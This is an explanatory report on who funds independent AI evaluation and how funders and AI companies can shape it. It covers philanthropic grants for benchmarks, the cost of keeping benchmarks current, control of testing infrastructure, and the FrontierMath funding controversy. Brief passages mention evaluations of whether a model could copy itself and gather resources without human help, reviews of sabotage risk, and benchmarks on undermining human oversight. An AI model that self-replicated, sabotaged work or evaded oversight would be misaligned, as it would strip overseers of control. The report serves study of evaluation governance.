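# Philanthropic Funding of Independent AI Evaluation and How to Protect It from Capture

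## Who tests AI systems and who pays for the tests

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by organisations that neither build nor buy them. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, test their own models before release. Because these companies also profit from the release, governments, customers and researchers want independent tests as well. Nonprofits and university groups funded by grants and donations do much of this testing. Donations let an evaluator avoid taking money from the company it tests, but they can make it dependent on a few donors, some with wealth in AI. The evaluator also still relies on the companies for other things it needs, including access to the models.

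### Evaluations, benchmarks, system cards and audits

An *evaluation* is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what risks it poses. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and the developers fixed safety problems the tests revealed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites this as evidence that outside testing changes what companies ship. Several of the people who wrote the survey work for evaluators it describes, so they have a stake in the case for more testing.

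A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a well-known benchmark of hard mathematics problems, in partnership with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The organization that builds a benchmark may not be the one that runs it. For example, a company can run an outsider's benchmark on its own model and report the score itself. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways to develop tests: a government builds the test, a government hires a contractor to build it, a third party builds it on a grant, or an AI company builds it directly.

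A *system card* is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 described an outside group's test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. That group later became METR, now one of the best-known nonprofit evaluators.

An *audit* is broader than a test. A qualified outsider examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, then vouches, to a stated degree, that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. When Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR reviewed the company's method, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits of a frontier company. They place it at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the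 auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. They roughly guess that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more.

### Five kinds of tester

Developers pay for their own tests. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence described the standard practice at a 2024 workshop as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In-house testers know the model best and have the most computing power, but they work for people who want to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

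Companies also invite outsiders to evaluate their systems. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the same workshop that her company used external "red teamers", who attack a system to find its faults, and specialist assessors such as the government institutes. It also supported research, including work with Stanford on HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, wants outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement a developer's expertise. This work is useful to the public, but the company decides whom to invite.

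Nonprofit evaluators rely mainly on donations. METR lists foundations, pooled funds, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and turns down donations that frontier companies' employees make or direct. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies (tokens are the units in which developers measure and sell the use of their models). Epoch AI, by contrast, has had contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, though it relies mostly on grants, above all from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is more than nine-tenths of all the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount.

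Academic groups combine funding from salaries, fellowships and research grants. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results more clearly, acknowledges a fellowship from the AI centre at ETH Zurich, Danish and British research grants, and a Google PhD fellowship, so some company money reaches academic groups too. Philanthropic grants in this field can be small. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member research group, for a public dashboard of evaluation results.

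For-profit evaluators charge fees, often to the developer. They include Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, and older firms that probe corporate networks for weaknesses or certify that a company's security meets a standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes the conflict of interest that arises when an evaluator sells services to the company it grades.

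Taxes fund the government institutes. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff. CAISI has far fewer resources than the UK institute. Nine countries and the European Union work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from November 2024, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). These institutes have no product to sell, but they answer to ministers, who may want a domestic AI industry to prosper.

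### Tracing the money

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is the closest thing to a full account of who pays for AI evaluations. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards from frontier developers to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were the developers' own. Other organisations were behind the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

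Outside testing is also thin because the same evaluators appear in different developers' cards. Some developers fund evaluators who help assess them. The evaluators share a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders.

In any small field, some funders would back several evaluators even if funders and evaluators were paired at random. The study therefore compared the observed concentration with what chance would produce and found it significantly higher. This makes chance a poor explanation but doesn't identify the cause. Few foundations may care about the subject, or evaluators may introduce one another to the same donors. Concentration doesn't prove that any funder has distorted a result, but it does mean that losing one funder, or a change in that funder's priorities, would affect many evaluators at once.

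By its own account, the map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it could be missing a lot. Brundage and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's documents often mention outside assessment without naming the assessors, which makes their funding impossible to trace. Contracts between developers and evaluators are also mostly confidential. Companies might provide a larger share of the money than the map shows, or there might be more donors.

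System cards are also a selective sample, because developers choose what goes into them. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* treats that choice as a source of power, since a company can draw attention to an evaluator's findings by featuring them. The pattern is nearly reversed in public scores gathered from a wider range of sources. Of the 134,652 reported scores in the EvalEval Coalition's record, 92% come from third parties and 8% from developers. Both counts can be right, because anyone with public access can run a benchmark on a released model and post the score, whereas a test before release needs the company's consent. Outside testing is therefore scarcer before launch, when it could still change the decision to launch.

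*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* drew on 186 release reports from developers and 248 third-party sources. It found that developers' reporting on social questions, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, was sparse and often superficial, and that third parties covered these questions more fully. A cut in outside funding would leave readers with very little information about them.

### Capture and the three dependences

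An evaluator is *captured* when its questions, methods or findings come to serve a narrow interest over the public's. This can happen without bribes or false results. If an evaluator stops asking awkward questions, even its accurate answers can mainly benefit the company it tests.

*Independence* is an evaluator's ability to choose its questions and methods, publish its findings and keep operating without the consent of anyone with a stake in the result. Continuing to operate is the hardest part, because many organisations could publish one harsh report, but fewer could still count on a grant and access to new models the following year.

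An evaluator can depend on interested parties for money, access to models, and the industry's people and ideas. Considering these needs separately helps because a rule that addresses one often does not address the others.

Brundage and colleagues find that evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. An evaluator that needs a particular funder to renew its support has a reason to please that funder. This is as true of a foundation or a ministry as of a developer, although a foundation without AI holdings has less at stake in any given score. An evaluator's own investments can also give it a financial stake in AI. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that the gains would come when its work matters most.

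Evaluators depend on developers for access even when their funding is independent. METR has a strict donations policy but still cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access. The passage of OpenAI's safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) provides for independent testing if the company thinks a model warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". Most third-party evaluations have given outsiders no view of developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Companies have a legitimate reason to limit access, since deep access to a model's inner workings could expose trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* tries to solve this problem with secure hardware. Whatever the reason for the limits, an evaluator that hopes to see the next model has an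 incentive to go easy on the current one.

Dependence on people and ideas is the hardest kind to see in financial accounts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated safety evaluators probably employ only a few hundred people worldwide on frontier AI. Many of the experts best able to do the work hold equity in frontier companies, which gives them a conflict of interest, but excluding them all may leave too few evaluators. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Elizabeth Barnes, writing as METR's head, said that METR competed directly with the companies for staff and that fundraising limited its hiring because of what the companies now pay. The need for industry talent therefore increases the need for money.

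*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) inferred a network of benchmarks, authors and institutions from a public registry. Three countries produced 83% of the output. The Gini coefficient for authority over benchmarks was 0.89, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one party holds everything). A small group therefore largely decides what counts as a good test, though these figures measure how central its members are and give little evidence of whom they favour.

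*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an opinion piece by a campaigner against extinction risk from superintelligence, takes a harsher view. It argues that METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute consistently avoid mentioning extinction, which makes them comfortable places for staff and funders. This is too strong as a general description, because METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, even if it doesn't use the word "extinction". But an evaluator can be close to developers without avoiding alarming subjects. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. An evaluator in that position may end up judging companies by a scheme it helped invent, and outsiders who think the scheme is wrong have no obvious place to take their objections.

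### Why buyers and sellers underfund good tests

A published evaluation closely fits the economic definition of a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the provider cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. Suppose a rigorous audit costs $500,000 and would save each of 100 hospitals $20,000 in checks of their own. The hospitals would save $2 million in total, but no single hospital will pay $500,000 to save $20,000, and each would rather wait for another to buy the report and then read it for free.

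Dave and colleagues class AI capabilities as a credence good, meaning that customers cannot directly assess their quality and rely on benchmark scores instead. A customer who cannot judge the model will usually struggle to judge the test as well. Careful testing costs more than careless testing, but the results look much the same on a leaderboard, so buyers have little reason to pay extra for it.

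Developers have the money to test AI systems, but their incentives discourage thorough tests. A company that funds one bears the cost and the embarrassment, while its rivals learn from the findings. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. A developer in that market will readily fund tests that make its product look good. Tests of the risks to third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model made easier, have no natural customer.

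Private demand may support some testing. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests product safety, as proof that companies will pay for certification when customers avoid goods without it. They also expect insurers to want accurate assessments of AI risk. Where this works, though, the money usually comes from the company under test, so the tester again depends on that company for funding. Taxes avoid the problem of hospitals waiting for one another to pay, and some laws now create demand directly. Illinois, for example, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

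Philanthropy currently covers part of the funding gap. A foundation can pay for a result that everybody uses because it does not need to sell the result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls such support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a robust system at scale. Unpredictable funding hurts evaluators that give their findings away, because they have few customers to fall back on when a donor leaves.

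## How foundations finance benchmarks that draw on several disciplines

A good benchmark needs someone to decide what is worth measuring, specialists to write and check the tasks, programmers to run the models, and eventually someone to replace the tasks that every model can do. Foundations pay for much of this work, but they fund new benchmarks more readily than the upkeep of old ones.

### The funder sets the question

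Coefficient Giving, the main donor to Epoch AI, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In November 2023 it called for proposals to build benchmarks for LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as running code or searching the web. The foundation expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. It closed the call in July 2024 after giving $25 million.

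The foundation prioritised what it called the "three Cs". *Construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. A survey question about happiness has low construct validity if people feel obliged to say they are happy. *Consequential tasks* are ones where success would matter outside the test, and the foundation wanted the hardest to take an expert in a well-paid profession a few hours or more. A *continuous scale* lets scores rise gradually, for example through partial credit. In exchange, the foundation would accept a benchmark that was expensive to run, needed human graders or had only ten or twenty tasks. It hoped the results would bring the views of sceptics and worried experts closer together.

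Open Philanthropy's second call, the *Request for Proposals* of February 2025, was stricter about subject matter and required new benchmarks to bear directly on a global catastrophic risk. The foundation particularly wanted tests of whether AI systems could automate AI research, master unfamiliar hostile environments, undermine human oversight or carry out cyberattacks. The tasks had to challenge world-class experts, probably for days, and applicants were to keep some of them secret. The call also offered money for research on testing methods and for better access to models. Grants could run from $200,000 to $5 million, according to Open Philanthropy's post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

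Applicants began with a form that the foundation advised them to finish within an hour. The applicants it liked then wrote a full proposal, which it expected to take two to six hours. A grant investigator worked with promising applicants on the plan and budget, so the funder could change a benchmark's design before anyone had written a task.

Two Stanford researchers who commented on a draft of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call later led projects funded under its calls. Percy Liang's project received $2,937,000 under the 2023 call, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. (Good Ventures is the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving.) Tatsunori Hashimoto's project received $1,922,145 under the 2025 call, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Robust AI benchmarks*. Open Philanthropy thanked both men by name in the published 2023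 call, and in a field this small the best advisers will often be the best applicants. But researchers who disagreed with the call's research question had less chance to say so before it was published.

### From the grant to a published test

One of the 2023 grants funded work in social science. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, received $1.7 million over two years in July 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark*. The center worked with researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Old Dominion University and the University of Notre Dame to test whether AI systems could evaluate, replicate and conduct research.

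Their first benchmark, *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, about nineteen months into the grant. In its 39 cases, agents try to replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences by repeating the work and checking whether the result holds up. The agent must gather the right information, design and run an analysis, and then judge the original claim against the new result. A computer scientist working alone might have scored only the final answer. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the agent must also write down its plan before it starts and then follow it. Social scientists adopted this rule, called preregistration, to stop researchers from trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

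The reference answers came from replication reports that human experts had written for a programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. The builders therefore already had expert judgements that they did not need to commission, which most benchmark projects lack.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 call required each grantee to deliver a suite of tasks and the results of at least one agent on them. Through the call, it funded LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Government institutes in Britain and America later used both in their pre-release testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so a private foundation's choice of subject had reached government testing within about a year.

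The required deliverables did not include upkeep of the first benchmark. The Center for Open Science describes its current work as a second benchmark, on the robustness of research findings, though it may well return to the first.

### What experts add and what their time costs

Domain experts know which parts of a job are difficult and which wrong answers look right. Social scientists know how to measure things that people define differently. Both kinds of knowledge matter most for safety benchmarks, which may measure "harm" or "bias" and have no answer key.

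For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers at universities and companies for about an hour each and sorted the transcripts into themes. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. To achieve high *inter-rater reliability* (the degree to which separate judges give the same answer), he put his experts through training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling, which he called "extremely hard to organize".

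Another developer treated disagreement as information. She said that what people regard as a stereotype varies across the world, so a benchmark should cover the range of views. If the builders drop every item on which the experts disagree, the benchmark will measure only uncontroversial harms, and a model could score well on it while offending half its users. Keeping the disputed items costs more because it means recruiting more raters from more places.

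*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) estimates the price of this kind of judgement. It uses records from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work, on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, it was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

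At those rates, a doctor who normally earns $150 an hour would charge roughly $200 to $225 an hour for the hardest work. Suppose one difficult task takes 40 expert hours to write, check and revise. At $215 an hour, 100 such tasks would cost $860,000, which is most of a $1 million grant and doesn't include the cost of running models.

The figures involve a conflict of interest because micro1 sells the labour that the paper describes as scarce. They also combine AI training work with evaluation and cover only people who chose to sign up. Still, they are decent evidence that hard judgement costs more than routine judgement. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost rises faster and faster as models improve, which a gap between the top and bottom quarters can't establish.

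### Why upkeep is harder to fund than a new test

A benchmark wears out even if nobody touches it. Esposito and Zhang describe this with a formal model in which a benchmark's validity, *B*, is the sum of what its items contribute:

*B* = Σ *ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Each item has difficulty *θ* and weight *ω* in the total, and *c* is the ability of the best current models. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty equals ability, because an item that every model passes or every model fails does not distinguish between them. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. As *c* rises, the easy items stop contributing and only a few hard ones still provide useful information.

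A benchmark's validity each year is what remains from the year before plus what new items add. Suppose a benchmark loses 40% of its validity a year. Without new items, 60% is left after one year and 36% after two. Keeping validity steady means replacing 40% of the original amount every year. The new items must be hard enough for the newest models, so they cost more than the ones they replace. A two-year grant pays for the benchmark's initial validity, but the cost of replacing items continues indefinitely.

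The model also shows that private funding can fall far short of what is best for society. If a benchmark's public value is 100√*I*, where *I* is the amount spent on it and both are in thousands of dollars, society does best when spending is $2.5 million. A company that captures only a fifth of the value does best by spending $100,000. The numbers are invented and a different curve would give a different gap, but a producer that keeps only part of the benefit would still spend too little. Esposito and Zhang want public funding for this reason, with live test items kept secret and the procedures for making them open to inspection.

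Their account is mostly theoretical, but interviews by Li and colleagues give it some support. Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset and treated updates as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and did not plan to. They lacked time, money and incentives. One had meant to keep improving his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it, and another could not easily get the new data an update required.

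The developers in industry, by contrast, said their teams constantly adjusted internal tests using customer logs, complaints and deliberate attacks. They did not use published benchmarks for these decisions. Companies have the money and feedback that outside developers lack, but they rarely share the results.

Five people recruited through the researchers' own contacts and social media are too limited a sample to show how common any of this is. They also worked on topics such as toxicity, bias and well-being, and a team that builds cyberattack tests for a government may hear from its users more often. Still, the incentives they describe are familiar from academic life. A new benchmark gives its builders a paper and the funder something to announce, while replacing thirty stale questions rarely produces either. Open Philanthropy also noticed that benchmarks were ageing. By February 2025 a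 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten humans in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and the foundation responded with a call for harder benchmarks.

### How much money reaches evaluation, and for what

In 2024, Open Philanthropy recorded $28 million in grants for technical AI safety, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to a LessWrong analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. That amount is small compared with the foundation's budget for all causes, which passed $1 billion in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

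Other philanthropies interested in AI spend less on testing or don't say what they spend. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety in early 2025. The programme covers safety research more broadly, so evaluation could have received at most that amount.

Humanity AI is far larger. Ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, pledged $500 million over five years, according to eWeek's *Humanity AI Pledges $500M to Put People at Center of AI Revolution* (2025). The coalition named five areas for its grants: democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Testing could fit under security, which includes holding developers to high standards, but evaluation is not its own area, and eWeek gives no amount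 for any of the five. None of the $500 million can safely be counted as evaluation funding until the coalition makes grants for that purpose.

A single foundation's priorities strongly influence what outside researchers measure. The 2023 call ruled out benchmarks of models' alignment, values, ethics or fairness. It also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests under attack, and broader studies of AI's effects, such as randomised trials in workplaces. Open Philanthropy ran a companion call for the broader studies. According to its *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*, that call closed after $2 million in grants. Capability benchmarks got $25 million. The gap might partly reflect a shortage of good proposals on real-world effects, but researchers also learn from such sums which proposals are likely to be funded.

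Three cybersecurity grants under the 2023 call add up to $6.7 million, more than a quarter of the total and about four times the Center for Open Science's grant. The other two, besides Stanford's, were $2,077,350 for New York University, recorded in Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, and $1,721,079 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the University of Maryland. In June 2025, the University of California, Berkeley received another $3,390,000 for a cyberattack benchmark, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

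A funder can shape the available evidence without anyone altering a result. Suppose two teams propose equally good benchmarks, one on cyberattacks and one on whether a medical chatbot gives worse advice to poorer patients, but only the cyberattack team is eligible for funding. That team works honestly and publishes accurate scores. Two years later, a policymaker finds good evidence on cyberattacks and none on the chatbot. Esposito and Zhang make a similar point about companies, which can shape a benchmark by choosing what goes into it. In their equation, an excluded item has a weight of zero, and a funder can in effect give a whole subject that weight by making it ineligible.

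Such choices can reasonably be defended. No foundation can pay for everything, and few customers pay for tests of catastrophic misuse, so a donor who concentrates on them may be filling the most serious gap. Open Philanthropy also considered whether its benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed that risk. But outsiders had little say in either judgement. When a forum commenter objected that tests like Cybench could not support real decisions, the foundation's representative replied that they were imperfect but useful evidence that already fed into governance proposals. By then the call was open and its criteria were settled. The obvious remedy is more funders with different priorities, but this works only if they pay for tests.

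### Who controls the means of testing

Money is one of several things that an evaluator may receive under conditions set by someone else. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) introduces a framework for classifying these things, called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence).

Power consists of *design authority*, which is control over what to test and how to score it, and *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access means the terms on which others provide those resources. Adequacy covers technical rigour and fit with the setting where people will use the AI system. Independence, in this scheme, also requires the ability to run the tests.

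Adan and colleagues searched public documents from November 2022 to December 2025 for evaluations that concerned African languages, users or institutions. They found more than 200 candidates, examined 47 closely and kept 12. Three researchers classified each case separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. The cases fell into three patterns of control.

| Pattern | Projects | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of the African participants |
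|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in two joint government tests; a Georgia Tech medical study; a Barcelona ultrasound study | External, or partly shared in one joint test | External | None or minimal in the joint tests; not assessed in the other two |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench; a Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan review | African-led | External, or none used | Partial for the three benchmarks; limited to critique or analysis for the other two |
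| Constrained independence | Lelapa, Sunbird and SAfriSenti | African-led | Partial for Lelapa; African-led for the others | Partial for Lelapa; high for the others |

Equipment shortages explain less of this than one might expect. The Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten co-authors from African institutions were credited with collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. SAfriSenti had no specific grant and collected more than 115,000 tweets in five Southern African languages using university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers. AfroBench covered 64 African languages but ran on time-limited credits from Google and OpenAI.

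Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. In the cases themselves, control of the design alone never raised a project above "partial". None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the conditions of AEF-1, a 2025 standard for independent testing, though few academic evaluations anywhere would do so.

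To find out whether these patterns occurred only in poorer countries, the researchers also classified the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya moved from labelling Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud and phishing in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring. Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. In the third exercise, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed, which adds a fourth pattern to the framework, *execution without design*.

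The division of labour may have made the automated scoring less accurate. In the third exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Those best placed to spot the errors had the least control over the scoring. The records do not establish whether this caused the errors or whether Canada and Kenya wanted to run models, and the reports may omit some roles.

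Adan and colleagues draw three propositions from the evidence. First, access without control can reproduce dependency, so institutes in a joint test should get direct access to the models and lead part of the work. Second, deciding what counts as harm is a question of governance as well as method, so evaluators from poorer regions should help write the frameworks. Third, project funding is poorly suited to standing evaluation capacity, because testing each new model release needs people and machines that outlast a project. None of the twelve projects documented all three of a permanent team, dedicated computing and a mandate of several years, though Kenya's institute had the team and the mandate.

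The proposition is plausible, but the sample was unlikely to provide evidence against it. The researchers looked for projects, so they mostly found project funding, and they had no comparison group with lasting support. METR and Epoch AI have become standing organisations largely on donations, so grants can evidently sustain an evaluator when a donor keeps renewing them and lets them cover the organisation's general running costs. The proposition is strongest for a single grant tied to a single benchmark, which is what the 2023 call offered.

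### Does a grant belong to the evaluator?

The PAAI study's definition of ownership affects how widely its findings apply. Adan and colleagues treated infrastructure as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controlled it for the funded period and the provider could not withdraw it at will. By this rule, a philanthropic grant counts as fully the evaluator's own, while free credits from a technology company count as only partly its own.

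Sunbird, a Ugandan group, used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors for its study of speech recognition. Hewlett did not help design the study and had no product being tested, and the study reports no provider limits on publication. By contrast, a company that supplies both the computing credits and the model being tested can end the work by closing an account.

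But the rule covers only the funded period, whereas the study's definition of independence includes continuing across model releases. Sunbird was rated "high", even though, according to its entry, continuing depends on renewal of the grant. If a grant counted as partial control, Sunbird would be classed with Lelapa, which ran on free Microsoft credits. Sunbird would still fit the pattern of constrained independence, but only SAfriSenti would still have both kinds of authority in full. The finding that full control goes with high independence would then rest on one project.

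The researchers also treated credits unevenly. They rated Lelapa's infrastructure authority "partial" because of its credits, as the rule provides, but rated Uhura and AfroBench "external" even though both ran on credits. They also rated IrokoBench "external", although it had support from the Lacuna Fund, a philanthropic pool, along with company credits. This is probably because Lacuna pays for data, while companies still controlled the computing and the models. That judgement is sensible, but it means the coders classified the grant by what it paid for rather than by its label.

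Classifying each resource twice, once for the grant period and once for after it ends, would be more accurate. Sunbird would have full control during the grant and little afterwards. The Center for Open Science would look much the same from July 2024 to July 2026, and its position after that would depend on what else it could raise. How much this matters depends partly on the donor, since a donor with money in AI companies has more at stake in a renewal than Hewlett did.

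Even this would miss the influence a funder has before the grant begins. Adan and colleagues separate the authority to set an evaluation's rules from the authority to supply content within them, and they found that Kenya wrote tasks within a framework that Singapore and Britain had set. The winners of Open Philanthropy's calls had much more freedom, because they chose their own methods, scoring and analysis. But they too wrote tasks within limits someone else had set, and under a rule based only on who holds the money, they would count as fully in charge.

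## How AI companies gain influence over benchmarks and evaluators

AI companies have their own models in the test, while a foundation that chooses a benchmark's subject usually does not. A company can offer an evaluator money, computing power, technical advice and access to its models. It can influence results without asking for a false score, by paying for evaluations, owning the questions, choosing which of its scores to publish, or just being a customer the evaluator hopes to win.

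### Payment for evaluations

Developers often buy evaluations for good reasons, such as finding a model's weaknesses before release. Arena (formerly LMArena), which runs a popular public ranking of chatbots, sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. According to its *AI Evaluations*, customers get detailed analyses of users' votes, samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times.

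An evaluator paid a fixed fee regardless of the score has no direct reason to inflate it, but may be tempted to do so to win the next contract. Every evaluation involves choices with more than one defensible option, such as how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work and whether a correct answer in the wrong format counts. If a model solves 30% of the tasks on its first attempt and 42% within three attempts, both figures are true, but an evaluator that wants the customer back may put 42% in the headline.

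Before taking a contract, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidising its customers, and it spends any profit mainly on its public research. This pricing is sensible, but if contracts help pay for the public research, losing a customer also reduces the money available for that research. Dave and colleagues compare evaluators that depend on developers' fees to credit-rating agencies before 2008, when bond issuers paid for the ratings.

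### Owning the questions: FrontierMath

A company that commissions a benchmark may get to see the test as well as the results, as happened with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and chose OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise.

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned all of them and could see the problems and solutions, except for a set Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors would therefore be tested on problems that only OpenAI, among AI companies, had been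 able to study.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Their agreement barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without permission. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI gave it only shortly before December 20, when it presented its o3 model and the model's record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in its paper a few hours before that presentation.

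Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. The agreement allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch AI hadn't done so systematically. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

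The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025 through a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied there that his organization should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide o3's development. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen.

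None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems, but a promise not to train on a test leaves a developer other ways to benefit from it. The developer could run several versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best, or see which branches of mathematics came up most and train on similar material from elsewhere. McAleese's statement rules out both, but outsiders had no way to check it.

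Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, though OpenAI would own these problems too and would receive the questions. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, that would suggest its developer had benefited from seeing the solutions.

However, fifty problems make a fairly weak check. If a model would solve 40% of the problems in each set on average, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 percentage points or more in about one comparison in twenty, so a real advantage of five or ten points could easily go unnoticed. A company with the questions could also hire mathematicians to solve them, though that would take deliberate effort and be much harder to explain away than a look at an answer file.

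Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its list of company work now includes the original FrontierMath commission and two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of which audited the benchmark's data. The list also includes a 2026 test of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic.

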